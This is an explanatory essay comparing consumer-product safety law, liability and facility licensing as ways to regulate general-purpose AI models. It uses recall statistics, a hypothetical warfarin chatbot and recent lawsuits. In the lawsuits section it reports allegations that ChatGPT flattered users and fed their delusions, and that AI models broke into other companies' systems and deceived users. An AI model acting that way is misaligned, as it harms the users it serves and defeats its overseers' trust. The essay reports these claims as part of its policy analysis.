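# Product-safety law or facility licensing for general-purpose AI models

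## One product, two kinds of danger

A general-purpose AI model, such as the well-known ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini, is a computer program that can do many kinds of task and serve as a component in many other products. Companies sell access to these models much as they sell other software, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union disagree about what sort of law should cover the sale. Some proposals borrow from consumer-product safety law, which lets a maker sell without permission but requires it to meet standards and recall goods that turn out to be dangerous. Others borrow from the licensing of nuclear and chemical plants, where an operator needs a permit before starting up and faces repeated inspections afterwards. Other options are approval before sale, as with medicines, and lawsuits after an injury. Each approach suits some dangers better than others,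 and a general-purpose model poses at least two kinds.

### What the models are and how people get them

Most earlier AI systems did one job. A bank that wanted to predict which borrowers would default trained a system on past loans with known outcomes, and had to train a new one for any other job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes a different process for general-purpose models. The developer takes a huge body of text, hides words at random, and trains the model to fill in the blanks. To do that well, the model has to form an internal representation of how words relate, which it can then use for tasks it wasn't trained on. Further training, called fine-tuning, can adapt the model to a particular task without rebuilding it. Fine-tuning doesn't require people to know how the original developer made the model, or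 the developer to know how they plan to use it.

The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on the subject, turns this into a definition. A general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many downstream products, whatever the form in which its provider sells it. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission has added a rule of thumb. A model counts if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, and the number of them that went into training is the model's training compute. (10^23 is a one with 23 zeros after it.)

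The Act also distinguishes a model from the AI system around it. A recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* describes models as essential components of AI systems but not systems themselves. ChatGPT is a system, and the models inside it change over time. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes Dots, an assistant that OpenAI now runs within ChatGPT, which browses the web, sends emails and makes purchases using whatever accounts the user opens to it. OpenAI routes different Dots tasks to different models, largely to save computing power. A customer may therefore use several models in an afternoon without choosing any of them, which already makes it hard to define "the product" for regulation.

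Dots comes with a subscription, which has cost $20 a month since 2 December 2026; before that, it came only with the $100 subscription. Businesses more often use an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send requests to a model and receive answers. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts Google's API traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens, or fragments of words, a minute, up 40 percent in three months. Firms can also use APIs to build a model into their own products, so people may encounter one in a drafting tool or a help desk without seeking it out. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models reached more than two million businesses, CTV News reported.

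In all these cases the model is hosted, meaning that it stays on servers run by its developer or a cloud company. Whoever runs the servers can filter requests, close an account or replace the model overnight. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the long list of numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable computers can download, run and alter them out of the developer's sight. Under the AI Act's preamble, in the annotated copy *Recital (99)*, an open-source model also has public information on its architecture and use, and a licence that lets people modify and pass on what they have downloaded. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications alike as ways of placing a model on the market, so the choice among them doesn't affect when the Act applies.

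OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. More than 100 million users pay, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese outlet DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google announced in August that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026). The weekly and monthly counts aren't directly comparable, and they shouldn't be added together because many people must use both services. Still, few consumer products reach so many people within four years of going on sale.

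### Many small injuries, or one very large one

The first kind of danger is diffuse harm, which comes from scale and consists of many separate injuries spread across users, each limited in size. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an example in which the assistant notices a rise in a household's internet bill and looks for a better deal. Suppose the assistant gets this wrong for one paying user in ten thousand, and each of them ends up with a contract that costs $200 a year more. With 100 million paying users, that makes 10,000 overcharged households and a total loss of $2 million a year. Only the number of paying users is real; the other figures are hypothetical.

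Diffuse harms can still be serious. The injury might be a wrong dose or a lost job instead of an internet bill, and the total might be enormous. The harm can also be hard to trace to any one product. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, recalls the argument that smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health. If the argument is right, the damage came from the spread of many devices and apps together, and a regulator reviewing each one separately would have found little to object to.

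The second kind of danger is a concentrated hazard, a single event that could cause very large losses. The standard example is a biological attack by someone who could not have made the weapon without a model's help. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, discusses an early exercise in which students without scientific training at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour with chatbots. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and gave advice on how to obtain them.

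Guha and colleagues were skeptical. They found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia and compared the alarm to the one over amateur synthetic biology around 2010, which had come to little. But they were comparing the chatbots of 2023, and today's models are far more capable, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models now on sale. Their other objection, that a rule on models could be poorly matched to the harm it is meant to prevent, holds up better. If the fear is a pathogen, a government might do more good by controlling laboratories and suppliers of raw materials than by controlling the model.

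The two dangers differ in what a regulator can learn about them, and this matters more for the choice of law than the size of the loss does. An accident with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening in any given year and a cost of $20 billion has an expected cost of $2 million a year, the same as the bad internet contracts. But overcharged households complain, so within a year the regulator has many cases and a fair estimate of the error rate. The chance of going ten years without the accident is about 99.9 percent, and it would still be about 99 percent if the risk were ten times greater. A regulator that has seen no accident in ten years has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the yearly risk is one in ten thousand or one in a thousand.

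One model can cause both kinds of danger because both come from the same abilities. Leicht gives the example of a tutor. A model that teaches children well has broad knowledge and explains things clearly, and a criminal would want the same abilities. Removing them to prevent the criminal use would also end the model's use as a tutor. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, lists both dangers together among the things general-purpose models might do. The list includes harmful bias against individuals and ends with an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city".

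A developer can leave the ability in the model and try to block its use. If it hosts the model, it can refuse certain requests and watch for suspicious accounts. It loses these controls once someone downloads open weights, so the same model may pose little concentrated hazard behind a company's filters and much more on a stranger's computer. How much more depends on how capable the model is, which has to be tested.

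### Three questions and four familiar answers

Every safety regime needs a trigger, the fact that brings a product or company under its rules. It must also assign the burden of proof by deciding who must show what, and how convincingly, before a sale may go ahead or must stop. Finally, it must give the enforcer some powers. American law handles these three elements very differently for four familiar objects.

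| | What triggers the rules | Who must prove what | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Selling it to consumers | The maker needs no approval; to force a recall, the agency must show a substantial hazard | Order a recall, repair or refund; seek fines |
| Car | Making or importing it for use on public roads | The maker certifies that it meets federal standards; the agency must show a breach or a safety defect | Order a recall; seek fines |
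| Medicine | Offering it to treat or prevent disease | The maker must show, before sale, that it is safe and works for a stated use | Refuse approval, or withdraw it later |
| Nuclear plant | Building or running a reactor | The operator must show, before starting, that the plant will adequately protect the public | Refuse a licence, inspect the site, order a shutdown |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. A toaster then stays on sale, while a new medicine stays off the market. For a concentrated hazard, where years can pass without informative evidence, the choice of who has to prove the case may therefore decide the outcome by itself. The type of product doesn't determine who bears the burden. In the European Union, for example, an authority must approve a car's type before the maker can sell it, which puts cars closer to medicines in the table.

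The trigger for regulation is hard to define for AI. Product rules depend on intended use: a toaster is for toast and a medicine is for a stated illness. Wang and colleagues point out that a hiring tool and a generator of children's stories may share nothing except the underlying model, so a rule aimed at the model can only use technical properties such as size and training compute. These are easy to measure but, in their view, often poor proxies for harm. Their argument is strongest for diffuse harms, which depend heavily on how people use the model, and weaker for the concentrated hazard, where the worry is what the model can do for anyone at all.

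The regimes in the last two rows of the table both require permission in advance, but for different things. Approval of a medicine covers a particular formula for a particular use, and it still applies to each pill after it leaves the factory and reaches the patient's home. A nuclear licence is granted to an operator at a site. The electricity customers buy is no more dangerous than electricity from a windmill, and the hazard stays at the plant, where the inspectors are. The licence covers what happens before anything reaches a customer and continues for as long as the plant runs.

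A general-purpose model fits neither pattern. Like pills, its outputs leave the company, and some could be dangerous in a way that electricity isn't. But part of the hazard may be inside the company. Leicht objects that product rules don't reach a model that its developer uses only internally, and counts losing control of such a model among the gravest risks. The EU has closed some of this gap. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include internal use that is essential to providing a service to others or that affects people's rights, though the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Site licensing has a different gap, because it doesn't cover an open-weight model that has been published and is no longer tied to any site.

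The dispute is over which row a consumer chatbot belongs in, and whether one row is enough. On one view it belongs with toasters, or at most cars, as a mass-market good whose maker should fix faults when they show up in use. People who worry mainly about the concentrated hazard answer that a government can't wait for faults to show up, and they would apply the medicine row to each new model or the nuclear row to its developer. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate the uses and their effects than the model. Leicht also rejects the product rows, arguing that they count harms without weighing them against benefits, and wants policy to aim at the companies, computing power and other inputs behind the models. That criticism is fair for liability but less so for medicines, where regulators do weigh benefit against risk, though only for one use at a time. A law could also use two rows at once,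 one for the chatbot and another for the company that trains the model. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they certify a reactor design separately from licensing a plant. A developer would then face two sets of rules about the same model, and overlapping requirements are already one of Leicht's main complaints about the AI Act.

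## Standards and recalls

People who would regulate chatbots like household appliances have consumer-product safety law in mind, which covers most of what Americans keep in their homes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency of about 500 people, oversees roughly 10,000 types of product, from cribs to garage-door openers, and approves none of them before sale. Its work mostly starts after a product is sold, when someone gets hurt or the maker notices a fault.

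### From the shop to the recall notice

The agency's main powers come from the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972. If a federal safety rule covers a product, its maker must have it tested and certify that it complies, and for children's products an accredited outside laboratory must do the testing. Only a little over 250 products had such a rule in 2020, according to *Actions Needed to Improve Processes for Addressing Product Defect Cases* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates agencies for Congress.

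For nearly everything else the standards are voluntary. Manufacturers, researchers and consumer advocates write them together in private bodies such as ASTM International, and the CPSC can't punish a firm merely for ignoring one. Since 1981 Congress has generally let the agency issue its own rule only if the voluntary standard wouldn't reduce the risk enough or too few makers would follow it. The agency must then publish a cost-benefit analysis and find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that nothing less burdensome would reduce the risk enough. To ban a product, it must find that no feasible standard would protect the public. Affected companies can challenge the rule and these findings in a federal appeals court, as Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety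 Act* explains. GAO found that the agency completed 35 mandatory standards between 2016 and 2020 and used the 1981 procedure for none of them. Congress has created quicker routes for particular goods, such as products for infants.

Because so little is checked in advance, the system depends on makers reporting problems. The CPSC gives a company 24 hours to report once it has information that a product may have a dangerous defect, and normally no more than ten working days to investigate if it is unsure. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. A dangerous product isn't necessarily defective. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a hammer, which isn't defective just because it can break a finger. The factors that decide whether a danger is a defect include how useful the product is, how badly it might hurt someone, who is likely to be hurt, and whether the danger is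 obvious. The threshold can still be low. A legal guide by Aaron Hall quotes federal regulations under which even one faulty unit can be enough if the possible injury is serious, and a maker that meets a mandatory standard may still have to report.

Most cases end with CPSC staff and the company agreeing on a plan. Staff first decide whether the product presents a "substantial product hazard" and grade the hazard A, B or C. Under the plan, the company may stop sales, warn buyers, or offer a repair, a replacement or a refund. The agency calls all of these recalls. Companies that use its Fast Track program start the recall within 20 working days, and staff ordinarily make no finding about whether the product is defective, according to CPSC's *How to Conduct a Recall*.

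If a company refuses to recall a product, the commissioners can order a recall, but only after a formal hearing, and the company can then challenge the order in federal court. Meanwhile the product stays on sale unless a judge stops it. In an emergency, the agency can ask a court to act against a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The court can order anything from a public warning to seizure. The agency seems to have used this power rarely. The Congressional Research Service suggests that such a risk is harder to prove, and that the ordinary process can bring much the same relief.

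### How well it works

The agency issued a record 542 recalls and warnings in 2025 (CPSC 2026). It publishes a warning when a company won't cooperate. Excluding warnings, Mays (2026), in *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, counted 422 recalls, which covered half as many items as the year before. Mays, a product-safety consultant, thinks this may mean that the agency now catches bad products before they spread, though a few very large recalls in 2024 could explain the drop equally well. Axios' *Injuries from recalled products reach 8-year high* (2025) reported that the 2024 recalls covered more than 83 million items and were linked to 869 injuries and at least 15 deaths.

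The share of recalled items that get fixed is harder to establish, because the available figures measure different things. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, gives a correction rate of 65 percent over 865 closed cases, but that includes stock still with manufacturers and shops, which is easy to pull. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) cites an estimate that 6 to 10 percent of recalled products are returned or thrown out. WSB-TV reported a figure of 22 percent for children's products recalled in 2022, based on research by the advocacy group Kids In Danger. The group's *KID Recall Reality Report* (2024) had sufficient data for only 34 of the 96 recalls it asked about, so the true share could be quite different. GAO adds that the official rate misses people who throw away a cheap product and never claim the refund. Even allowing for that, a recall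 probably fails to reach most of the items already in people's homes.

Delay is the other weakness. CPSC staff aim to reach a preliminary finding within 85 working days of opening a case and to agree on a remedy within 90 more, about eight months in total. In the 2019 fiscal year, which included a government shutdown, they met the 85-day target in 12.5 percent of cases. GAO found that 78 of 131 cases between 2016 and 2019 took more than three months to reach the preliminary finding, and six took more than a year. Ordered recalls take even longer. The agency had brought six such cases since 2010, and most lasted more than a year, including one that lasted almost seven years.

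Those clocks start when the agency opens a case, which may be long after the first injury. Product Safety Letter's *PIRG Urges Changes to CPSC's Recall System* (2026) describes above-ground pools whose straps could give small children a foothold. Early knowledge of the problem dates to 2011, but the resulting recalls came in 2025. Before issuing six of its 2024 warnings, the agency already had reports of a total of ten deaths, according to U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Safe at Home in 2025* (2025).

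### Cars and CE marks

American car law has the same basic structure but more mandatory standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for parts such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their cars meet them. No official has to approve a design before the car goes on sale, though NHTSA later buys and tests some cars. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and offer a free remedy.

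Self-certification is quick when the standards fit the product, but a new kind of car that doesn't fit them can face slow prior approval. *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, by the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favors light regulation, gives an example. One standard requires a foot control for the brakes, which makes little sense in a car without a driver. General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018. NHTSA reviewed the petition for 15 months before seeking public comment, and GM withdrew it in 2020 without having received an answer.

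Cars are also recalled for software defects. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation of more than two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the repair as an over-the-air update. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was good enough, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. Sending the update was faster than establishing the defect or finding out whether the repair had worked.

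The European Union requires more before the sale but still leaves most of the checking to the maker. For goods such as toys, machinery and electrical equipment, EU law sets essential requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies supply the technical detail. A product that follows the harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In a procedure called conformity assessment, the maker analyzes the product's risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. For riskier goods, an independent organisation called a notified body must also check the design or the production process.

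National authorities then carry out market surveillance. They take samples from shops, demand the technical file, and can order a withdrawal or a recall. They share warnings through the Safety Gate network, which carried 4,137 alerts in 2024. Most other consumer goods carry no CE mark but must still be safe, and their makers must document a risk analysis. An American maker whose product has no mandatory standard can often start selling it without documenting such an analysis. The EU's AI Act also applies conformity assessment to some uses of AI.

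### The case for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics makes the fullest argument for leaving AI to rules like these. It doubts that any single framework could suit a family of technology that checks factory parts, assesses loans and writes code. It also argues that a rule written early is likely to forbid useful things while missing harmful ones, which economists call targeting errors. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products apply whatever tool the offender used. Until agencies know more, the Center would have them enforce those laws, grant waivers, run pilot programs and collect evidence, an approach it calls strategic forbearance.

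The approach also suits general-purpose models in particular, for two reasons. Most of their faults show up only in use, because no developer can list in advance everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask. And a company that hosts its model can change it for all users at once, which a manufacturer cannot do with toasters it has already sold.

The Center's advice rests on the idea of option value, which holds that an irreversible decision may be worth delaying if the delay will bring information. Suppose a safety rule would cost companies $100 million, which they could not recover if the rule proved pointless. The harm it would prevent is equally likely to be $180 million or $20 million. Imposing the rule today prevents $100 million of harm on average, so it only breaks even. Now suppose the government waits a year, during which a tenth of the harm happens and complaints reveal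 which figure is right. If the harm is large, the rule still prevents $162 million of it, for a gain of $62 million. If the harm is small, the government drops the rule. Waiting is therefore worth $31 million on average, while acting at once is worth nothing. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the year bringing evidence and the harm during it being bearable.

The Center's example is private spaceflight. In 2004 Congress stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing rules to protect the people on board commercial spacecraft, except after a serious incident. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. The Center credits this approach with helping to build an industry that now flies reusable rockets, and says the FAA has enough flight data to write sensible rules. It says the restriction was due to end in 2023, but Congress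 has since extended it to 2028. The example is good evidence that waiting can help an industry grow, but weaker evidence that governments start regulating once they have learned enough.

### A chatbot and a blood thinner

A hypothetical case shows how far standards and recalls would work for a chatbot. Some users who take warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting, ask the chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding. The chatbot nearly always warns them, but once in 500 conversations it tells them to go ahead. If 100,000 people ask in a year, about 200 get the dangerous answer.

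Whether the CPSC could act on a chatbot depends on the word "article". The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), as published by govinfo, defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" made or distributed for consumers. It doesn't matter that many people use the chatbot for free, since courts have counted leased goods and promotional gifts as consumer products. But the familiar examples are all physical things. A chatbot inside a talking toy could plausibly count as a component, and Crowell & Moring's *Playtime With AI* (2026) reports that three senators wrote to the agency about AI in toys early this year. It is much more doubtful that the same chatbot on a website would count as a consumer product.

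Courts hearing injury lawsuits have faced a similar question about what counts as a product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a California court that defined a product as a physical article and a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance", and a chatbot fits neither definition. Sharkey would classify AI as a product because of the scale of harm it can do. Judges read the safety statute broadly, so they might also treat AI as a product, but a company could contest the point for years before anyone addressed the warfarin problem.

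Other limits on the agency's reach are clearer. The Act excludes medical devices, so a chatbot whose maker sells it for diagnosis or treatment would fall under the Food and Drug Administration. EU law similarly treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and usually requires a notified body to check software that informs treatment decisions. A general chatbot can answer the same medical questions without going through either process, provided its maker doesn't promote it for medicine. The Act also defines "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, so it doesn't cover the financial harm from an assistant that signs thousands of households up for overpriced internet contracts.

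If the chatbot does fall under the Act, the CPSC would watch for injuries through a sample of emergency rooms and through death certificates. Internal bleeding caused by the chatbot's advice would look like any other internal bleeding in a warfarin patient, and the hospital would have no particular reason to ask about a chatbot. With only a handful of cases nationwide, the sample might include none. The company could find cases far more easily by searching its own logs for conversations that mention both drugs, so the duty to report within 24 hours would be more useful here than it is for toasters.

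The civil penalties for ignoring that duty are small, however. The Act caps them at $15 million for a related series of violations, before adjustment for inflation. A company with 100 million subscribers paying $20 a month would collect that much in under six hours. Criminal charges may be a better deterrent. In 2025 the CPSC and the Justice Department obtained the first criminal sentences of company executives under the Act.

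A defect in a chatbot has to be a rate of error, and somebody has to decide what rate is too high. A toaster with a bad wire has the bad wire every time an inspector opens it. If a chatbot answers a question about warfarin wrongly once in 500 times, an inspector who asks 100 times has only an 18 percent chance of seeing the wrong answer, and would need about 1,500 tries to have a 95 percent chance. Rewording the question may change the odds. Every chatbot would be defective if one bad answer were enough, as one faulty unit can be for physical goods, and none would be if errors were treated as a known risk of a useful tool, like a hammer's. The factors in the regulations point to a standard between these two. The possible injury is grave, the people asking are vulnerable and can't see the danger, and a safe answer is easy to give. On those facts, one wrong answer in 500 looks like a defect,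 but a company could reasonably argue that a tired pharmacist errs at least as often.

The chatbot would breach no standard, because no mandatory consumer-product standard covers what software tells people about drug interactions. Under the statute (OpenJurist, *15 USC 2056*), a standard consists of performance requirements, warnings or instructions. The agency could try to require a warning to consult a pharmacist, or to cap the share of wrong answers on a fixed list of drug questions. But Wang and colleagues describe how test questions often don't resemble what people ask in practice, so good scores are weak evidence of performance on real tasks. Developers could also train their models on the list. Writing even a voluntary standard often takes years, by which time the model would probably no longer be in use. The agency would have to argue the case without a standard, and GAO says such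 cases are generally more complex because staff have no clear rule to measure the product against.

The remedy is much easier because the company can add a filter or adjust the model overnight for every user, without anyone returning a product. It can also find the 200 people who got the bad answer and write to them. Williams found that recalls work best when the company contacts buyers directly, which most makers of household goods can't do because they don't know who the buyers are. Correction could therefore be nearly complete for a hosted model. The fix might still miss other wordings of the question, as Tesla's update may have missed some inattentive drivers, and it wouldn't reach already downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

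### Dangers that don't arrive one at a time

The warfarin problem is fixable because it repeats. Two hundred bad answers a year show up in the logs, and an early one can prompt a repair that protects everyone who asks later. A concentrated hazard doesn't produce this kind of record. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, there might be no injuries for years and then a great many at once, too late for a recall to help. The option-value argument also fails here. Years without injuries provide almost no information about a rare risk, so the average gain of $31 million disappears, and the harm during the wait could be the whole catastrophe.

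The CPSC's system for grading hazards is poorly suited to unlikely but catastrophic harms from AI models. A hazard is Class A if death or grievous injury is likely, or if serious injury is very likely. It is Class B if death is possible but unlikely. An attack with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening would therefore be Class B however many people it might kill, the same grade as a heater that could conceivably kill one person.

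Defenders of the template can rightly point out that the duty to report doesn't depend on injuries, and neither does the power to go to court over an imminent hazard. If a developer's tests showed that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a rule like the CPSC's would require it to tell the government the next day. That warning would be very useful, but it's less clear what the government could do next. It would be hard to call a remote danger imminent, or to call broad knowledge of biology a defect when the same knowledge makes the model a good tutor.

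The Center's spaceflight example provides another reply, because the law allowed the FAA to write rules early if something went badly wrong. That safeguard suits accidents that kill a crew but not a pandemic. The same law let passengers accept the risk by signing a form. People under the flight path had signed nothing, so to protect them the FAA kept its power to license launches and enforce safety standards from the start. A chatbot user who relies on bad advice is roughly in the passenger's position, although few users give informed consent. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, so they would be in the position of people on the ground. Read this way, the Center's best precedent supports light rules for diffuse harm and licensing for concentrated harm.

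Its warning about targeting errors still applies to any such licence. Officials who write detailed rules for a catastrophe that nobody has seen will be guessing, and the brake-pedal standard shows how long a bad guess can stay in force. A more modest change would keep free entry to the market but require developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and hand over the results, so that evidence would accumulate even in years without accidents. American product law imposes no general duty of that kind on goods without a mandatory standard. The European technical file comes closer, because the maker has to write down the risks before selling and an inspector can ask to see the analysis before anyone gets hurt.

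## Liability after harm

A lawsuit, unlike a recall, doesn't depend on an agency having authority over chatbots. Anyone injured by a product can sue, including people who never bought it, and a court can order the company to pay damages. The maker needs no permission to sell, but the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to take care beforehand. Most of the American rules belong to tort law, the law of wrongful injuries, which state judges have developed case by case. The European Union will soon apply new product liability legislation.

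### What a victim has to prove

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Following common industry practice isn't always enough to avoid liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that went to sea without a working radio receiver. Most tugs did the same, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI safety standards already have some legal force, since a court can use them as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

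Since the 1960s, most American courts have applied strict liability to defective products, holding the seller liable even if it took all reasonable care to avoid the defect. Sharkey links the change to mass production, which left customers unable to judge what went on in the factory. In the standard example, a hairline crack makes a soda bottle explode in someone's hand. The victim doesn't have to find out who made the mistake, because the bottle clearly didn't match its design.

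Someone harmed by a chatbot's bad advice usually has to argue that the design is defective, not that one copy was badly made, because every user gets the same model and it works as its maker built it. Some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most now use some form of risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs the benefits of the design against its dangers. Under the strictest version, which few states have adopted, the victim must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the danger. A victim can also claim that the maker failed to warn of a danger that wasn't obvious.

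The chatbot that sometimes tells warfarin patients to take ibuprofen would probably fail all of these tests. Suppose five of its 200 dangerous answers a year lead to serious bleeding, at a cost of $300,000 each, and a filter to catch the two drug names would cost $500,000 a year. The filter is the alternative design, and omitting it saves the company $500,000 while allowing $1.5 million of harm. A user might also reasonably expect a warning that the chatbot gives nearly everyone else. Causation would be harder to prove, because the patient would need a record of the conversation and would have to show that the ibuprofen caused the bleeding.

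This reasoning looks a lot like negligence, so strict liability helps less with design defects than its name suggests. Whether a chatbot is a product or a service still matters, because doctors, accountants and others who sell their judgment are generally liable only for negligence. If a chatbot is a product, the case can focus on the chatbot itself instead of its engineers' conduct, and other companies in the supply chain may also be liable. Sharkey argues that a model built into someone else's app could count as a defective component. She also cites a Supreme Court case about a company that delivered turbines without asbestos parts, which others added later. The Court held that the company could still have a duty to warn the people who worked on the turbines. By analogy, a developer that learns of dangerous alterations to its model may have to warn people or add safeguards.

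### The chatbot cases

The best-known American ruling on this question came in a case that never went to trial. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the app's design had made him emotionally dependent on one of the characters in a harmful way, and that the company hadn't warned families of the danger. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them.

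In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, rather than claims about ideas or expression in the conversations. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

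The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that weren't immediately available. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view, which doesn't bind other courts. Settlements also weaken one of Sharkey's main arguments for liability, that lawsuits make information about dangers public.

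A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises a different question, because the people shot weren't using the chatbot. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would face the same defence if they sued.

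On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that the chatbot feeds delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a further complaint about models that broke into other companies' systems and deceived users. OpenAI points to its protections for children and says it is reviewing misaligned models.

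The states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Some also want a court to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A state judge would then decide what a licensing agency would normally decide, with no technical staff and only the evidence the two sides chose to present.

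These suits rest mainly on consumer-protection law, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains. The central question is whether OpenAI sold a dangerous product and lied about it, so the states may not need to win the argument over design defects. New Mexico used this approach against Meta. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. In August 2026 Meta also agreed to settle with nearly every state for up to $18 billion. Florida's earlier suit against OpenAI, filed in June, does include product-liability and negligence claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*.

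No court has yet decided whether the eight states' allegations are true. OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis. Even if the states win, their theory depends on deception, so it would be much harder to use against a developer that openly described its model's dangers and sold it anyway.

### The European directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or on a remote server, which settles much of the argument over whether it is a product or a service. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The directive, which each member state has to write into national law, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Because developers replace their models so often, most commercial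 chatbots should soon fall under the new rules.

Information isn't a product, however, so product liability may not cover a chatbot's bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours rather than minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen. That argument is probably wrong, because the answer is part of how the software performs, whereas the newspaper only printed someone's words, but the courts haven't yet ruled on this.

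The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. Once the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The warfarin patient could, for example, get the chatbot's logs, the company's test results and any internal warnings about drug questions.

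If a company withholds evidence after such an order, the court must presume that its product is defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

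The presumption that matters most for AI applies when the victim still faces excessive difficulty proving the case after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity. The victim then only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the company can try to prove otherwise. A patient who couldn't explain how a neural network came to give bad advice could win by showing that it probably gave that advice and that the advice probably caused the bleeding.

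The directive entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the households with overpriced internet contracts would have to rely on other laws. A company can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault in using or supplying AI, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

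A crime by a user doesn't reduce the company's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the damage. That could help the victims of an AI-assisted attack, but they would still have to persuade a court that a model which answered a criminal's questions was defective.

### A model bill and a liability shield

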